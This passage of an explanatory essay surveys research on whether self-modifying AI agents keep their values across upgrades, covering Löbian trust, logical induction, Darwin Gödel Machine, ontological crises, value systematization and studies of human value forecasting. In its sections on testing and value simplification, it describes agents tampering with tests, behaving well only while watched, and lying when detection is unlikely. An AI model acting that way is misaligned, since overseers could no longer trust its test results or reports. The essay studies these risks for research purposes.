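| Second successor | T₁ | T₀ | T₀ |
| Third successor | T₀ | None of these theories | None of these theories |

The third successor can still build a device if it can check all the device's actions beforehand, but it can't approve another reasoner like itself. The table also shows that each successor, though it may be faster, can't prove some truths that its predecessor could. Starting with a higher-numbered theory allows more upgrades, but still only a finite number. A hospital that wants a thousand upgrades has to start with T₁₀₀₀, so it must choose the number before the first upgrade.

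All four agents have the same goal. The chain stops because the fourth agent can't prove that a fifth would share the goal, or at least serve it reliably.

### Knowing the goal but not the moves

The scheduler tried to prove a property of every roster its successor might issue, without predicting which one the successor would choose. It had little choice, because if it could work out the rosters in advance, it could issue them itself and would not need a successor. In *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of imagining minds greater than one's own.

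The chess computer Deep Blue is the standard example. The wiki article *Vingean reflection* recounts that Deep Blue's programmers ran it against Garry Kasparov without knowing which moves it would play. They were still justified in believing that it was trying to win, because they knew how it searched through possible continuations. A chess player must likewise trust its own future thoughts before it has them. In the article's example, a player wouldn't spend another minute thinking if it expected to spend that minute trying to lose.

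An agent may therefore predict its successor's goals correctly and have no idea what the successor will do next. The goal can even yield a prediction about results. Someone who knows that Deep Blue is trying to win, and that it is very good at chess, can expect the game to end in checkmate or resignation without foreseeing a single move. (In a game as small as noughts and crosses the difficulty disappears, because anyone can work out the best play.)

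The programmers knew Deep Blue's goal from its design. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes another way to infer a goal when the design doesn't reveal it. If an agent's past actions have had consequences that can be described compactly, one may guess that those consequences are its goal and expect more of the same. This is riskier, because the pattern may not hold in new conditions. Anyone who had watched the apple-gathering agent only in its 25-step games could have described its success compactly, but would have been wrong about what it would do in a long game. A scheduler that turns itself into a neural network may have no better way to infer its successor's goal, since training doesn't produce a piece of code that specifies the goal.

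### Replacing proof with probability

The cautious scheduler requires certainty, but it might do better to estimate how likely its successor is to choose well. Ordinary probability theory is poorly suited to this because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Under that assumption, a statement such as "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is 7" should have probability 0 or 1, even though a reasoner who hasn't done the calculation would sensibly say one in ten.

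In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues gave a method for assigning such probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains it in terms of betting. Traditionally, beliefs count as rational only if no bookmaker can offer a set of bets that the believer will accept and is certain to lose on. But a bookmaker who has done more of the mathematics can always win money from someone who has done less. Logical induction therefore requires only that nobody can exploit the beliefs easily, where ease depends on the length of the betting strategy's description and the amount of computation it needs. The probabilities become better calibrated as the reasoner thinks for longer, so in the long run about 10% of the statements it rates at 10% are true.

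Probabilistic reasoning helps with self-trust because Löb's theorem doesn't hold for it, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013. An agent can expect its successor's conclusions to be mostly right without already being able to prove each one. Armstrong didn't show that any particular agent would trust its successor. Still, one participant in the LessWrong discussion *seeking collaborators* switched from the approach based on Löb's theorem to probability because the solutions looked much less suspicious to them.

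However, the improvement comes only in the long run. Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. A long-run guarantee doesn't establish whether a scheduler facing a single irreversible upgrade has been computing for long enough.

*Understanding Trust* sketches proofs that certain probabilistic agents would not modify themselves. It defines one agent as trusting another if, given the chance, the first would not prefer to modify the second. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it, so the property repeats over time as a tile repeats across a floor. The agents in the paper use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent chooses what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would be in.

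The easiest result concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, with an action for every possible observation. If the environment responds only to the agent's outward behaviour, a policy that involves self-modification can do no better than one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The assumption fails for Miller and colleagues' gunman, who looks inside the agent. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything at once never has to trust a later decision. A powerful agent would have to do some of its thinking later, as situations arise.

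An agent that decides one step at a time can get a worse result than it would by planning all its steps together. Demski and colleagues imagine asking such an agent twice to press a red or a green button, and wiping its memory of the first choice in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other self presses red. Red is then worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it presses red. If it does so both times, it gets $5 instead of $10. The agent therefore has a reason to rewrite itself into one that plans both choices together.

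Their strongest theorem assumes that coordination failures of this sort don't occur and shows that the step-by-step agent then never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent needs to know only that its later actions will come from the same decision rule, not what those actions will be, which is the kind of trust that Vingean reflection calls for. But the proof needs two further assumptions that are hard to accept. The first is that each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. The second is that the agent can estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it knew what the choice would be, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

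An unsigned, unreviewed note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken this last assumption. It argues that if the agent's estimate is off by ε, the error does not grow in the proof, so no self-modification looks more than ε better than making no change. The agent would still need a way of learning that reduces ε to zero.

Demski and colleagues observe that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because at any finite time, some of the consequences are still to come. They regard even the theorems they hope for next as "woefully unrealistic". It is still an open question when one logical inductor should trust another. *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS, lists this question as a project, with one inductor representing human scientific progress and the other AI.

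### Replacing proof with tests

Proving that an upgrade will raise expected utility for the rest of a machine's life usually takes too long to be practical. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) keeps the idea of a program that rewrites its own code but replaces the proof with testing. The program is a coding agent, a language model with software that lets it edit files and run programs, so improving its own code is an ordinary coding task.

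The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round it picks some of them as parents, and each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent. The system then tests the new agents and adds the promising ones. Because it keeps older agents as well as the current best, a line that looks unpromising can still produce good agents later. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the result as a growing tree of agents that explores many paths in parallel.

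The agents can't change how the system chooses parents or maintains the archive, so the standard of success is outside their control. People chose that standard, and no agent has to decide whether its successor will keep a goal. In Schmidhuber's design, by contrast, the machine holds the utility function and checks each rewrite against it. Some other systems are less restrictive than the one with the archive. *Hyperagents* and *Gödel Agent*, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), also make the procedure for modifying the agents editable.

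Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's score on coding benchmarks doesn't match its potential for improving itself. An agent that writes excellent code may have mediocre descendants. They propose judging an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. This is closer to the original Gödel machine, which evaluated a rewrite by everything that would follow from it.

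Values are harder to test than coding ability. A coding benchmark checks whether a program works, so an agent gets the same score whether it cares about its users or only about passing. An agent that cares only about passing also has a motive to tamper with the test. If the scheduler judged its successors by the number of shifts recorded as filled, one might score well by editing the record.

Suppose the hospital designs a better test, using realistic situations in which a scheduler that has stopped caring about free days would make a detectable error in at least one of every 100 rosters on average. The chance that such a scheduler completes n rosters without a detectable error is then at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So 299 clean rosters would be decent evidence that the upgraded scheduler still cares about free days. They would be much weaker evidence about a scheduler that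 ignores free days only during an epidemic, if the test includes no epidemic, and worthless against one that can recognise a test and behaves well until it is over.

A proof would cover the epidemic, as long as its axioms describe epidemics correctly. For a neural network, however, nobody knows how to state "cares about free days" as a property of its parameters, which the proof would require. One compromise is to prove something less ambitious. Amin, in the 2026 conference paper *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, suggests that a self-modifying system should accept only changes that come with proofs, so that its programmers can still establish properties of the whole system. A hospital could require a proof that no upgrade will ever roster a nurse for two shifts at once. That guarantee would hold even if the scheduler's goal about free days changed completely.

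## An agent that reduces many values to a few simpler ones

A hospital can demand a proof about double shifts because anyone can write that rule down. Concern for free days is much harder to write down, because it involves questions such as whether a day of compulsory training counts as free, or whether a free Tuesday makes up for a lost Saturday. The scheduler may handle such cases consistently without having a formula for them, as people do. But if a redesign will rebuild the scheduler from scratch, it seems to need a formula to pass on, and it would have to understand its own values very well to find one.

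### The argument from specification

In steps, the argument runs:

1. To keep its values through a redesign, an agent must specify them for whatever builds the successor.
2. The specification must be explicit, because the builder can't consult the agent's own sense of what it means.
3. If the values are complex, an explicit description will leave something out unless the agent's introspection reaches the simpler elements from which the values are built.
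4. So an agent with complex values can keep them through a redesign only if it can reduce them, by introspection, to simpler elements.

Honesty illustrates the difficulty behind step 3. *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* describes three people who all value it. One pays attention to whether she can fully endorse what she is saying, another to whether listeners might take his words more strongly than he intended, and the third to whether rigorous methods support the statement. The specification "be honest" could produce any of these three forms of honesty.

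People who agree on a moral verdict may not know which principle explains it. Most people think it wrong to push someone to his death to save five others from a runaway trolley. Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* lists four explanations that philosophers have offered: pushing uses the victim as a means, it initiates a harm, it is a physical assault, or it causes the harm more directly than the good. Each explanation yields a different rule for new cases. A successor with the wrong rule would still share its predecessor's verdict on the trolley case but might disagree about others.

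Introspection may also give the agent a false picture of what it values. *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* proposes defining an agent's values as the ones in its model of itself. Suppose a random number that an agent has just seen raises or lowers the price it puts on an object. If its self-model leaves the number out, the effect counts as a bias, and the price it would have given without the effect expresses its values. The case for calling the effect a bias is stronger if the agent, whenever it notices the effect, stops its future self from seeing such numbers.

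This definition makes step 3 easy to satisfy, since the self-description can't be wrong about the values. But if the scheduler's self-model omitted free days, the redesign would end its concern for them, and by this definition the scheduler would have lost nothing. Self-models also change. A reader of the proposal imagines a philosopher who takes heroin and keeps changing his mind about whether the drug serves his real preferences, although the experience stays the same, so the values he handed on would depend on when he wrote them down.

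### Keeping values without describing them

An agent might avoid step 1 by leaving the part that carries its values unchanged. If the scheduler consists of a planner and a separate module that scores rosters, it can replace the planner and keep the module without having to specify its values or understand the module.

But the module scores whatever the planner shows it. Suppose it rewards blank squares in the roster, and the new planner leaves a square blank when a nurse is on standby. The module hasn't changed, but it now counts nurses on standby as free. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes the same problem for an agent that is supposed to disturb the world as little as possible. The agent has to calculate its impact through its own model of the world, so as it learns more, its measure may drift away from what people would call a low impact. The agent also has an incentive to adjust the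 model until the measure looks good.

Step 2 looks weaker if the old agent can judge the new one. The hospital could keep the old scheduler running and let it veto the new one's rosters, since the old scheduler could recognise a bad roster without being able to define a good one. Zhao points out that people make most everyday moral judgments this way, quickly and effortlessly, through processes that are very hard to formalise. A working judge is therefore a kind of specification, even though nobody can read it.

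The judge has to understand what it is judging, though. Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *Ah Motiva 2*, gives the example of a parliament faced with a technology it can't understand. The parliament may be able to deal with any issue its members raise, but power will pass to those who can use the technology. The old scheduler could be in the same position if its successor stopped drawing up rosters and began negotiating contracts with staffing agencies. It would also have to keep up with a successor that the hospital built to be faster.

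Finally, step 3 matters less if tests can catch whatever the description leaves out. The old scheduler could mark a thousand rosters as acceptable or unacceptable without giving reasons, and its successor would have to reproduce the marks. As with the clean rosters discussed earlier, this works only for the kinds of roster included in the thousand. The old scheduler must also mark the rosters correctly, which it may not do if a case is new to it too.

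So the conclusion in step 4 is too strong. An agent may keep values that it could never have described if the redesign is modest, the successor describes the world in the same terms, and the old agent can check the successor's work. All these methods become less reliable when the successor describes the world in terms that the old agent doesn't have.

### When the agent replaces its model of the world

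An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains and how it behaves. If an agent defines its goal in terms of one ontology and then adopts another, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent taught classical physics that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, and its new ontology may not include atoms. A human example, from LessWrong's *ontological crisis*, is a believer who loses faith in God and has to work out what to care about.

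An agent could avoid the crisis by caring only about its own inputs, because the list of possible inputs stays the same whatever it believes about their causes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, works this way and always tries to maximise its reward signal. Like Hibbard, de Blanc wants the agent's goal to be about the world rather than the signal.

He proposes to translate the goal instead. His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. When the agent takes an action x, a table T^x gives the probability of each next state, and another table A gives what the agent will observe in each state. The old model, O₀, and the new one, O₁, have the same actions and observations because the agent still has the same body.

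The translation is a map φ from the new model to the old one. For each new state, φ gives a probability distribution over old states. If U is the old utility function, the new state s has the utility

U′(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U(r),

summed over the old states r. The old utility function therefore judges the new world, but only after φ has translated that world into old terms.

The choice of φ should depend on how the models behave and not on what anyone has named their states. If the two models are identical apart from the names, φ should simply match the names up, and if they are almost identical it should almost do so. De Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old model to the new one, which need not be an exact inverse. He then looks for the pair of maps that minimises

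Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree and grows as they come apart. For the first term, one takes a new state, translates it into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back and compares it with the new model's own prediction. The second term compares what the two models lead the agent to observe. The other two terms make the same comparisons in the opposite direction. (De Blanc's displayed formula has an extra map in each of the A terms, so that the tables no longer fit together. The version here follows his explanation in words.)

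He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four locations, and it wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Then it discovers there are five locations. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, and the table uses the best φ found. In the last column, the agent's goal is instead to stand in the third of the four old locations.

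| New location | Translation into old locations | Utility if the goal is the right-hand end | Utility if the goal is old location 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent walks to the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. With the other goal, it prefers new location 4 but gives the middle of the corridor about half of the full score.

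The translation can't be perfect, because four states can't fully represent five. If the agent is at the left end and moves right, the new model gives location 2 a probability of 1, but the route through the old model gives it only 0.715, which adds −ln 0.715, or about 0.34, to the total. De Blanc notes that translating a state there and back nearly recovers the original information. The middle location is recovered least accurately. It maps back to itself with a probability of only 27.6%, and otherwise almost always to one of the two neighbouring locations.

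The corridor agent keeps its goal of standing on the right without reducing it to anything simpler or needing a reason for it. This is only a small counterexample to step 4, because the agent begins with a complete list of states and an explicit utility for each. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. He also leaves open what to do when the new model is continuous or divides time differently.

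The scheduler could easily run into that last difficulty. Its old roster has one square per day, and a blank square means a free day. Its new model works in hours. If a nurse finishes a night shift at 7 a.m. on Tuesday and starts again at 7 a.m. on Wednesday, the roster shows Tuesday as blank. Under the old goal, the scheduler never had to decide whether a day that begins with seven hours of work is free.

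Translation also makes some value changes predictable. De Blanc suggests that programmers might list many possible ontologies and translate the utility function into all of them before switching the agent on. The agent could then look up what it would want if any of these ontologies turned out to be right. If it encountered an unlisted ontology, it would know only the procedure for arriving at its new utility function. According to LessWrong, changes in an agent's ontology could also go undetected by others until they go wrong.

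### Value systematization

De Blanc tries to preserve an agent's goal, whereas *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes a process that replaces it, in which the agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo compares this with the history of science. Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity, and evolutionary theory explained most animal behaviour as the result of traits that had increased genetic fitness. A successful theory of this kind covers what people already knew and answers questions that the older theories couldn't.

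In science, one trades simplicity against fit with the data. With values, Ngo says, the trade is between simplicity and "conservatism", by which he means keeping the values and goals one already has. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare. They have to accept some very unwelcome conclusions along the way, so the theory appeals mostly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. (One commenter on the essay would call utilitarianism only an attempt at systematization, and a failed one, because it gives up too much.)

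In Ngo's milder examples, someone may extend her concern for the people around her to a much wider circle, turn many separate worries about harm to nature into an identity as an environmentalist, or grow from a child who wants to win games into an adult who wants large achievements. But people seldom feel an urge to systematize their taste in food. *Morality seems like the domain where humans have the strongest instinct*, a comment on the essay, suggests that even the urge to systematize morality may belong mainly to modern, educated Westerners, who learned the habit from science and applied it to values.

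Ngo expects AI systems to start with a mixture of values that earned them reward in training. A system that valued curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might reduce these to a simpler goal, gaining power over the world. One that valued obedience and human morality might come to want whatever people would have wanted in some ideal setting. He thinks such shifts would be hard to predict or detect.

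The usual training method changes a network in small steps, which favours the values it already has. But networks also tend towards simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency. Ngo guesses that early general AI systems will be more inclined than people to keep their existing values, because they have more capacity and data and so less need to simplify.

Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose an AI system wants to acquire resources, and its developers then fine-tune it in settings where money is the only resource. Wanting money earns as much reward there as wanting resources, so if wanting money is also simpler, the broader value may disappear. The two processes can work together. If an agent absorbs all its values but one into a single broad value, the remaining one looks disproportionately complicated, and the agent may drop it.

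### Honesty and kindness become one value

Suppose the scheduler also answers the nurses' questions. It has a rule against lying, and it tries to be kind to whoever asks. After a while it comes to see honesty and kindness as ways of promoting the staff's well-being, because honest answers help people plan and kind ones spare them distress.

In an ordinary week nobody would notice the difference. The change even helps the scheduler decide some cases its old values left open, such as whether to tell a nurse why she lost her Saturday when she hasn't asked and the reason would hurt her. It now compares how telling her and keeping quiet would affect her well-being.

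Then a nurse asks directly, and a lie would comfort her. Suppose the comfort adds 3 units of well-being, but the loss of trust if she discovers the lie removes 20. If q is the probability that she finds out, lying increases expected well-being when 3 is greater than 20q, or when q is below 0.15. The old scheduler wouldn't have lied at any value of q. The new one lies whenever its chance of being caught is below 15%, so it will lie more often as it gets better at hiding things, even if its values don't change any further.

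Tests for lying would probably miss this, because the tester checks the answers, so q is close to 1 and the scheduler tells the truth. Ngo similarly suggests that an AI system that seems well behaved may come to treat good behaviour as a means rather than a final goal, with little visible change until it is in a position to act differently. New circumstances might even trigger the systematization. He compares this with a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election.

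The simplification also drops part of kindness. The old scheduler was kind to the person in front of it, but the new one will refuse a crying nurse a free day if three others, who haven't asked for it, would each benefit half as much from it.

How much of the scheduler's honesty survives when its values are reduced to well-being depends on what kind of honesty it started with. If the scheduler was concerned that listeners might read too much into its words, well-being captures part of that concern, because false beliefs often harm people. Very little survives if the scheduler instead needed to fully endorse what it said, because that need had nothing to do with the listener's welfare.

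### Whether an agent has any reason to simplify

Thane Ruthenis, who once held a very similar view, objects in the comments that an agent has no motive to systematize its values. If it values X, Y and Z for their own sake, and W is a simpler value that generates all of them, it should go on caring about X, Y and Z. It may use W as a shortcut when it has to plan quickly, but it will check from time to time that W still leads to X, Y and Z. The realistic agent described earlier reasons the same way, since it scores every rewrite by its present utility function. The agent would need a desire for simplicity strong enough to outweigh X, Y and Z before it gave them up for W, and Ruthenis points out that having no values would be simpler still.

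He explains the human cases differently. People think about the world at several levels, such as friends, social groups and countries. It helps to translate values to a higher level, so that "I like Bob and Alice" becomes "I like people", and to store the result for quick use. An ideal agent would remember that the higher-level value is only a tool, but people forget this and come to hold it as a value in its own right.

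Ngo replies that moving to a higher level often changes the lower one. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea, mixed up with their theology, that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings. Afterwards they realised that this idea had never been properly defined. Many values are similarly ill-defined. For example, people who condemn lying can't always say what counts as a lie. An agent can keep such values if it accepts the gaps in them, but Ngo expects it to systematize if it wants clear preferences over a wide range of situations.

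Their dispute centers on an example from Ruthenis, in which someone wants a certain gear to turn once a minute. Ruthenis asks why that desire should change when the person learns what the whole machine does. Ngo answers that the gear wears down and loses atoms, so it becomes unclear what counts as the same gear, and "the gear that drives the piston" may be a much simpler thing to care about. Ruthenis calls this change a discovery about what the person already wanted, like learning that one has the wrong bank account number for a friend and sending the money to the right one. That description fits if there was already a fact about which gear the person meant. If the old desire didn't distinguish between the part and its function, there was nothing to discover, and the person has to choose between them.

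Wei Dai asks why a conflict between values needs fixing at all, since people often follow whichever value feels stronger at the moment. He suggests several reasons why people simplify their values anyway. Explicit reasoning requires values in symbolic form, and people can handle only so many symbols. Moral philosophers may be competing for status by proposing simple theories that fit many intuitions. Ordinary people may want to show that they hold locally popular values, which is easier if those values are easy to recognize. Or they may carry over a taste for simplicity from beliefs, where it works very well. Dai isn't sure how any of this applies to AI. An agent that could reason explicitly about thousands of values at once wouldn't need to simplify them for reasoning, and an agent with no audience would have no reason to simplify them to gain status or display popular values.

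Ngo's general answer is that highly capable minds will probably have ways to notice and correct thoughts that "don't make sense". Wei Dai asks what "don't make sense" means. If it means contradictory, an agent can remove the contradiction with a special rule for that case and keep both values. If it means complicated, Ngo is assuming the preference for simplicity that he was supposed to explain.

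Zhao's work is directly relevant to Wei Dai's last suggestion. He gives a reason to prefer simple theories in both science and ethics, though it applies to ethics only if there are moral truths. Suppose there are ten possible duties, such as keeping promises and returning kindness. If they are independent, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of duties that hold and duties that don't. If a single feature explains them all, and there are 20 candidates for that feature, only 20 combinations are possible. If all the combinations under each hypothesis are equally likely, a combination that both hypotheses allow is about 51 times as probable under the simple one. The simple hypothesis is therefore more likely to be true, unless it was much less plausible to begin with. This may be so even if it contradicts a few moral judgments, because those judgments could be mistaken.

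Zhao argues that if there are no moral truths, judgments can't be mistaken in this sense and the argument fails. The same seems to hold for an agent's goals. The scheduler's wish to give nurses their free days isn't an estimate of anything, so it can't be an error, even if a simpler goal leaves it out. An agent therefore has a reason to simplify its values if it regards them as attempts to discover what is right, but not if it regards them only as what it happens to want.

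The agent may simplify its values anyway. Zhao quotes the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who rejected moral realism but still looked for general principles because he wished to be "whole and interconnected in my person". Zhao replies that a personal taste can't justify moral demands on other people. But an agent with a strong taste for simplicity would systematize its values whether or not it had good grounds for doing so.

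### Whether the simple value replaces the old ones

Jan Kulveit doubts that people who claim to have one simple value really do. Many who call themselves hardcore utilitarians seem to him to have a somewhat confused verbal part that fights, and sometimes suppresses, their other parts. Another commenter compares a stated value system to a map, and says that someone who follows the map where it doesn't match the ground will probably feel bad, because her real values are still there.

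Ngo replies to Kulveit that some people systematize far more than others of similar intelligence, so their systematizing needs its own explanation. He also thinks that completely systematizing one's values and completely conserving them are both undesirable, and says that finding the right amount would take a theory of mind and morality that nobody has yet. These replies leave Kulveit's objection that an agent is internally divided largely unanswered. If Kulveit is right, the single principle an agent states may describe only the part of it that talks, so asking for that principle is a poor way to learn what the agent will do.

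Benson-Tilsen goes further and doubts that human values are separate things that could be collected and reduced. A friendship, for instance, consists of many habits of attention, memories and skills. One notices a friend in the street more readily than an acquaintance, and seeks him out for activities that go better with him. If someone deleted every memory and mental model connected with the friend and left only a warm feeling on seeing him, the friendship would probably fade. Benson-Tilsen calls such values "diasystemic", meaning that they are spread across the whole mind.

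Even a liking for blueberries is spread out in this way. Liking them requires knowing what they are, which one learns by seeing, picking and eating them. The value therefore depends on eyes and hands, or on substitutes for them. A note that reads "likes blueberries" is useful only to a mind that can already find them. This also weakens step 3 of the argument from specification, because even if introspection reached the simplest elements, a list of them might not be enough to rebuild the value.

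Benson-Tilsen limits the claim to human values at present, and allows that a more cleanly designed mind might keep its values separate from its abilities. People can also partly separate theirs, for example by writing down that someone is a good friend and trusting the note later. He thinks a commitment to deciding things by parliament isn't diasystemic even in humans, because it constrains many parts of the mind without being made of them, as a table supports objects without being made of them.

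Ngo had already conceded part of this in 2023. He writes that an AI system's values will be entangled with the concepts it uses to predict the world, so that a value is simple only relative to those concepts. "Doing what God wants" is a short description for a believer and of little use to anyone else. He also admits that a simpler value may need a more complicated world model to carry it out, which makes it unclear how much simpler the agent becomes overall. (Networks trained to predict their own internal states do become simpler, but that concerns their parameters and not the number of things they want.)

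Looking inward may also create values. Benson-Tilsen imagines someone who has used her voice only for speaking, then concludes that God gave it to her so that she could sing, and comes to value singing too. Her new value came from interpreting something that was already there. An agent that set out only to describe its values could change them in the same way.

### Required, likely or a change in itself

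An agent can keep its values without reducing them. The corridor agent translated its goal without simplifying it, and an agent can sometimes copy a value or judge its successor itself. If Benson-Tilsen is right about minds like ours, reduction might not be enough to keep an agent's values.

Some agents will plausibly reduce their values anyway, especially if training rewards simplicity or they often have to decide cases that their old values don't cover. But the evidence comes almost entirely from human moral thinking, and Ngo calls the idea very speculative. One commenter accepts it as a description of how training changes values, but not of what happens when an AI system suddenly gains the power to modify itself, because such a system may lack the restraints that people have. Ngo asks why an account that fits human self-reflection shouldn't also fit AI. The commenter answers that the system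 might follow idiosyncratic considerations, in which case its values could become simpler in a quite different way, or not at all.

Whether the reduction changes the agent's values depends on what the agent would now choose. Ruthenis describes a psychopath who loves money and power and would get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. The thrill never outweighs what he would lose, so he can simplify his values by deleting the urge and still act exactly as before. The scheduler's old goal didn't determine what to do about the blank Tuesday, so a new goal that does determine it doesn't contradict the old one. But the old scheduler would firmly have refused to tell the comforting lie, and the new one tells it whenever q is below 0.15. That is a change of values, even if the broad value grew naturally out of the narrow ones.

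The scheduler could use this distinction to forecast changes in its values before a redesign. It could take each broad value it might adopt and look for cases where that value would reverse a firm judgment based on its present values. It would quickly find the case of the comforting lie. Predicting which broad value it will adopt is harder. "The staff's well-being" and "the staff's satisfaction with the roster" would lead to the same decisions on almost every ordinary day, but the second would give the scheduler a reason to hide bad news from all the staff.

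## People who forecast how their own values will change

People forecast their own values whenever they choose a career, get married or get a tattoo. Psychologists have compared these forecasts with the changes people later remember or report. Philosophers have asked whether people can sensibly rely on such a forecast when the choice itself will change what they care about.

### The end of history illusion

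The best-known evidence comes from *The End of History Illusion* (2013), for which Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They recruited most of them through the website of a French television programme about happiness. About four in five participants were women.

In the study of values, 2,717 people rated how important ten basic values, such as security, success and hedonism, were to them. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be "reporters", who gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, or "predictors", who gave the ratings they expected to give in ten years. They measured change as the size of the difference between each person's two sets of ratings, regardless of direction.

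The researchers compared people's predictions about the next ten years with the memories of people ten years older. For example, 30-year-olds predicted how much their values would change by age 40, and 40-year-olds reported how much theirs had changed since age 30. People predicted less change than the older group remembered. The same was true for five personality traits and for preferences, such as a favourite food or best friend.

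| What people rated | Participants | How far predicted change fell short of remembered change |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | 7,519 | about 0.3 standard deviations |
| Values | 2,717 | about 0.9 standard deviations |
| Preferences | 7,130 | about 0.4 standard deviations |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. These gaps are rough conversions from the published regression coefficients of 0.14, 0.46 and 0.19, and assume groups of about equal size. The gap for values was smaller among older people, but it was still present in those over 50.

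Quoidbach and colleagues called this the "end of history illusion", because people seem to think they have just become the person they will remain. They suggest that people like their present values and don't want to think of losing them, or that people find change hard to imagine and conclude that it is unlikely. Their data can't test either explanation.

In a further study, 170 people said how much they would pay for a concert. Those who named their current favourite band would pay $129 on average to see it in ten years, while those who named their favourite from ten years ago would pay $80 to see it that week. The science writer Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, doubts that this comparison is fair, because people know how an old favourite's later albums turned out and may have already seen the band several times.

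### Expecting no net change

Jarrett's main complaint is that these surveys didn't follow anyone over time. The people who predicted how much they would change may have been right, and those who reported how much they had changed may have exaggerated.

Quoidbach and colleagues partly tested whether people accurately remember how much their personalities have changed. They used a separate survey in which 3,808 Americans took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a scale of agreement where 1 means no change, the two tests scored 0.52. People who recalled their past personalities scored almost the same, at 0.51, while people who predicted their future personalities scored 0.65. This suggests that the first group remembered about the right amount of change and the second group expected too little. But the American survey used a different questionnaire, and the researchers had no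 such check for values, where the gap between remembered and predicted change was largest.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a subtler problem, which the blog post *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains with an example. Someone scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion. She expects her score to move by 15 points in the next ten years, but she has no idea which way. Her best forecast is therefore 50, halfway between 35 and 65. She seems to have predicted no change, even though she expects one.

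Let x be her present score, X her future score and E an average over what might happen. The survey recorded |E(X) − x|, which is 0 in this example. The size of the change she expects is E|X − x|, which is 15. The first quantity is never larger than the second and is often much smaller. Reporters don't have this problem, because each has lived through one actual change and can report its size. So the groups could differ even if every forecast and every memory were perfect.

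The study of preferences has a similar weakness. If each of five preferences has a 40% chance of changing, the best guess for each one is "the same". Someone who makes that guess five times seems to predict no changes, although she should expect two. Quoidbach and colleagues collected these answers on a four-point scale, from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", and then reduced them to two categories. With the full scale, the coefficient falls from 0.19 to 0.06, which is still statistically significant, but much of the apparent gap seems to have come from reducing the answers to two categories.

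The original paper's best defence is a follow-up that asked 1,163 people how much they had "changed as a person" or would change. People can answer that without predicting which way they will change, and they still expected less change than others remembered. But the question is very vague and doesn't ask about values. According to the blog post, readers of Ellenberg's criticism reanalysed some of the original data and found that the illusion largely disappeared. The post concludes that any real effect is probably much smaller than the original paper suggested.

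### Asking the same people again

Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, did what Jarrett had asked for. They followed 155 American college students for a year and another 203 for the four months around their graduation. At the start, the students rated their personality and values and predicted their later ratings. At the end, they rated themselves again and tried to recall their first answers.

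Across all the measures, the students changed 0.72 standard deviations more than they had predicted and 0.51 more than they remembered. The difference between predicted and remembered change, which was all the original surveys could detect, was only 0.18.

The first two figures probably overstate the error. People who fill in the same questionnaire twice give slightly different answers even if they haven't changed. For one of the personality measures, the correlation between answers two weeks apart was about 0.8. This inconsistency counts as actual change, but it affects predictions much less because people make them in the same sitting as their present rating. Ellenberg's problem also remains, since the students had to predict a single score.

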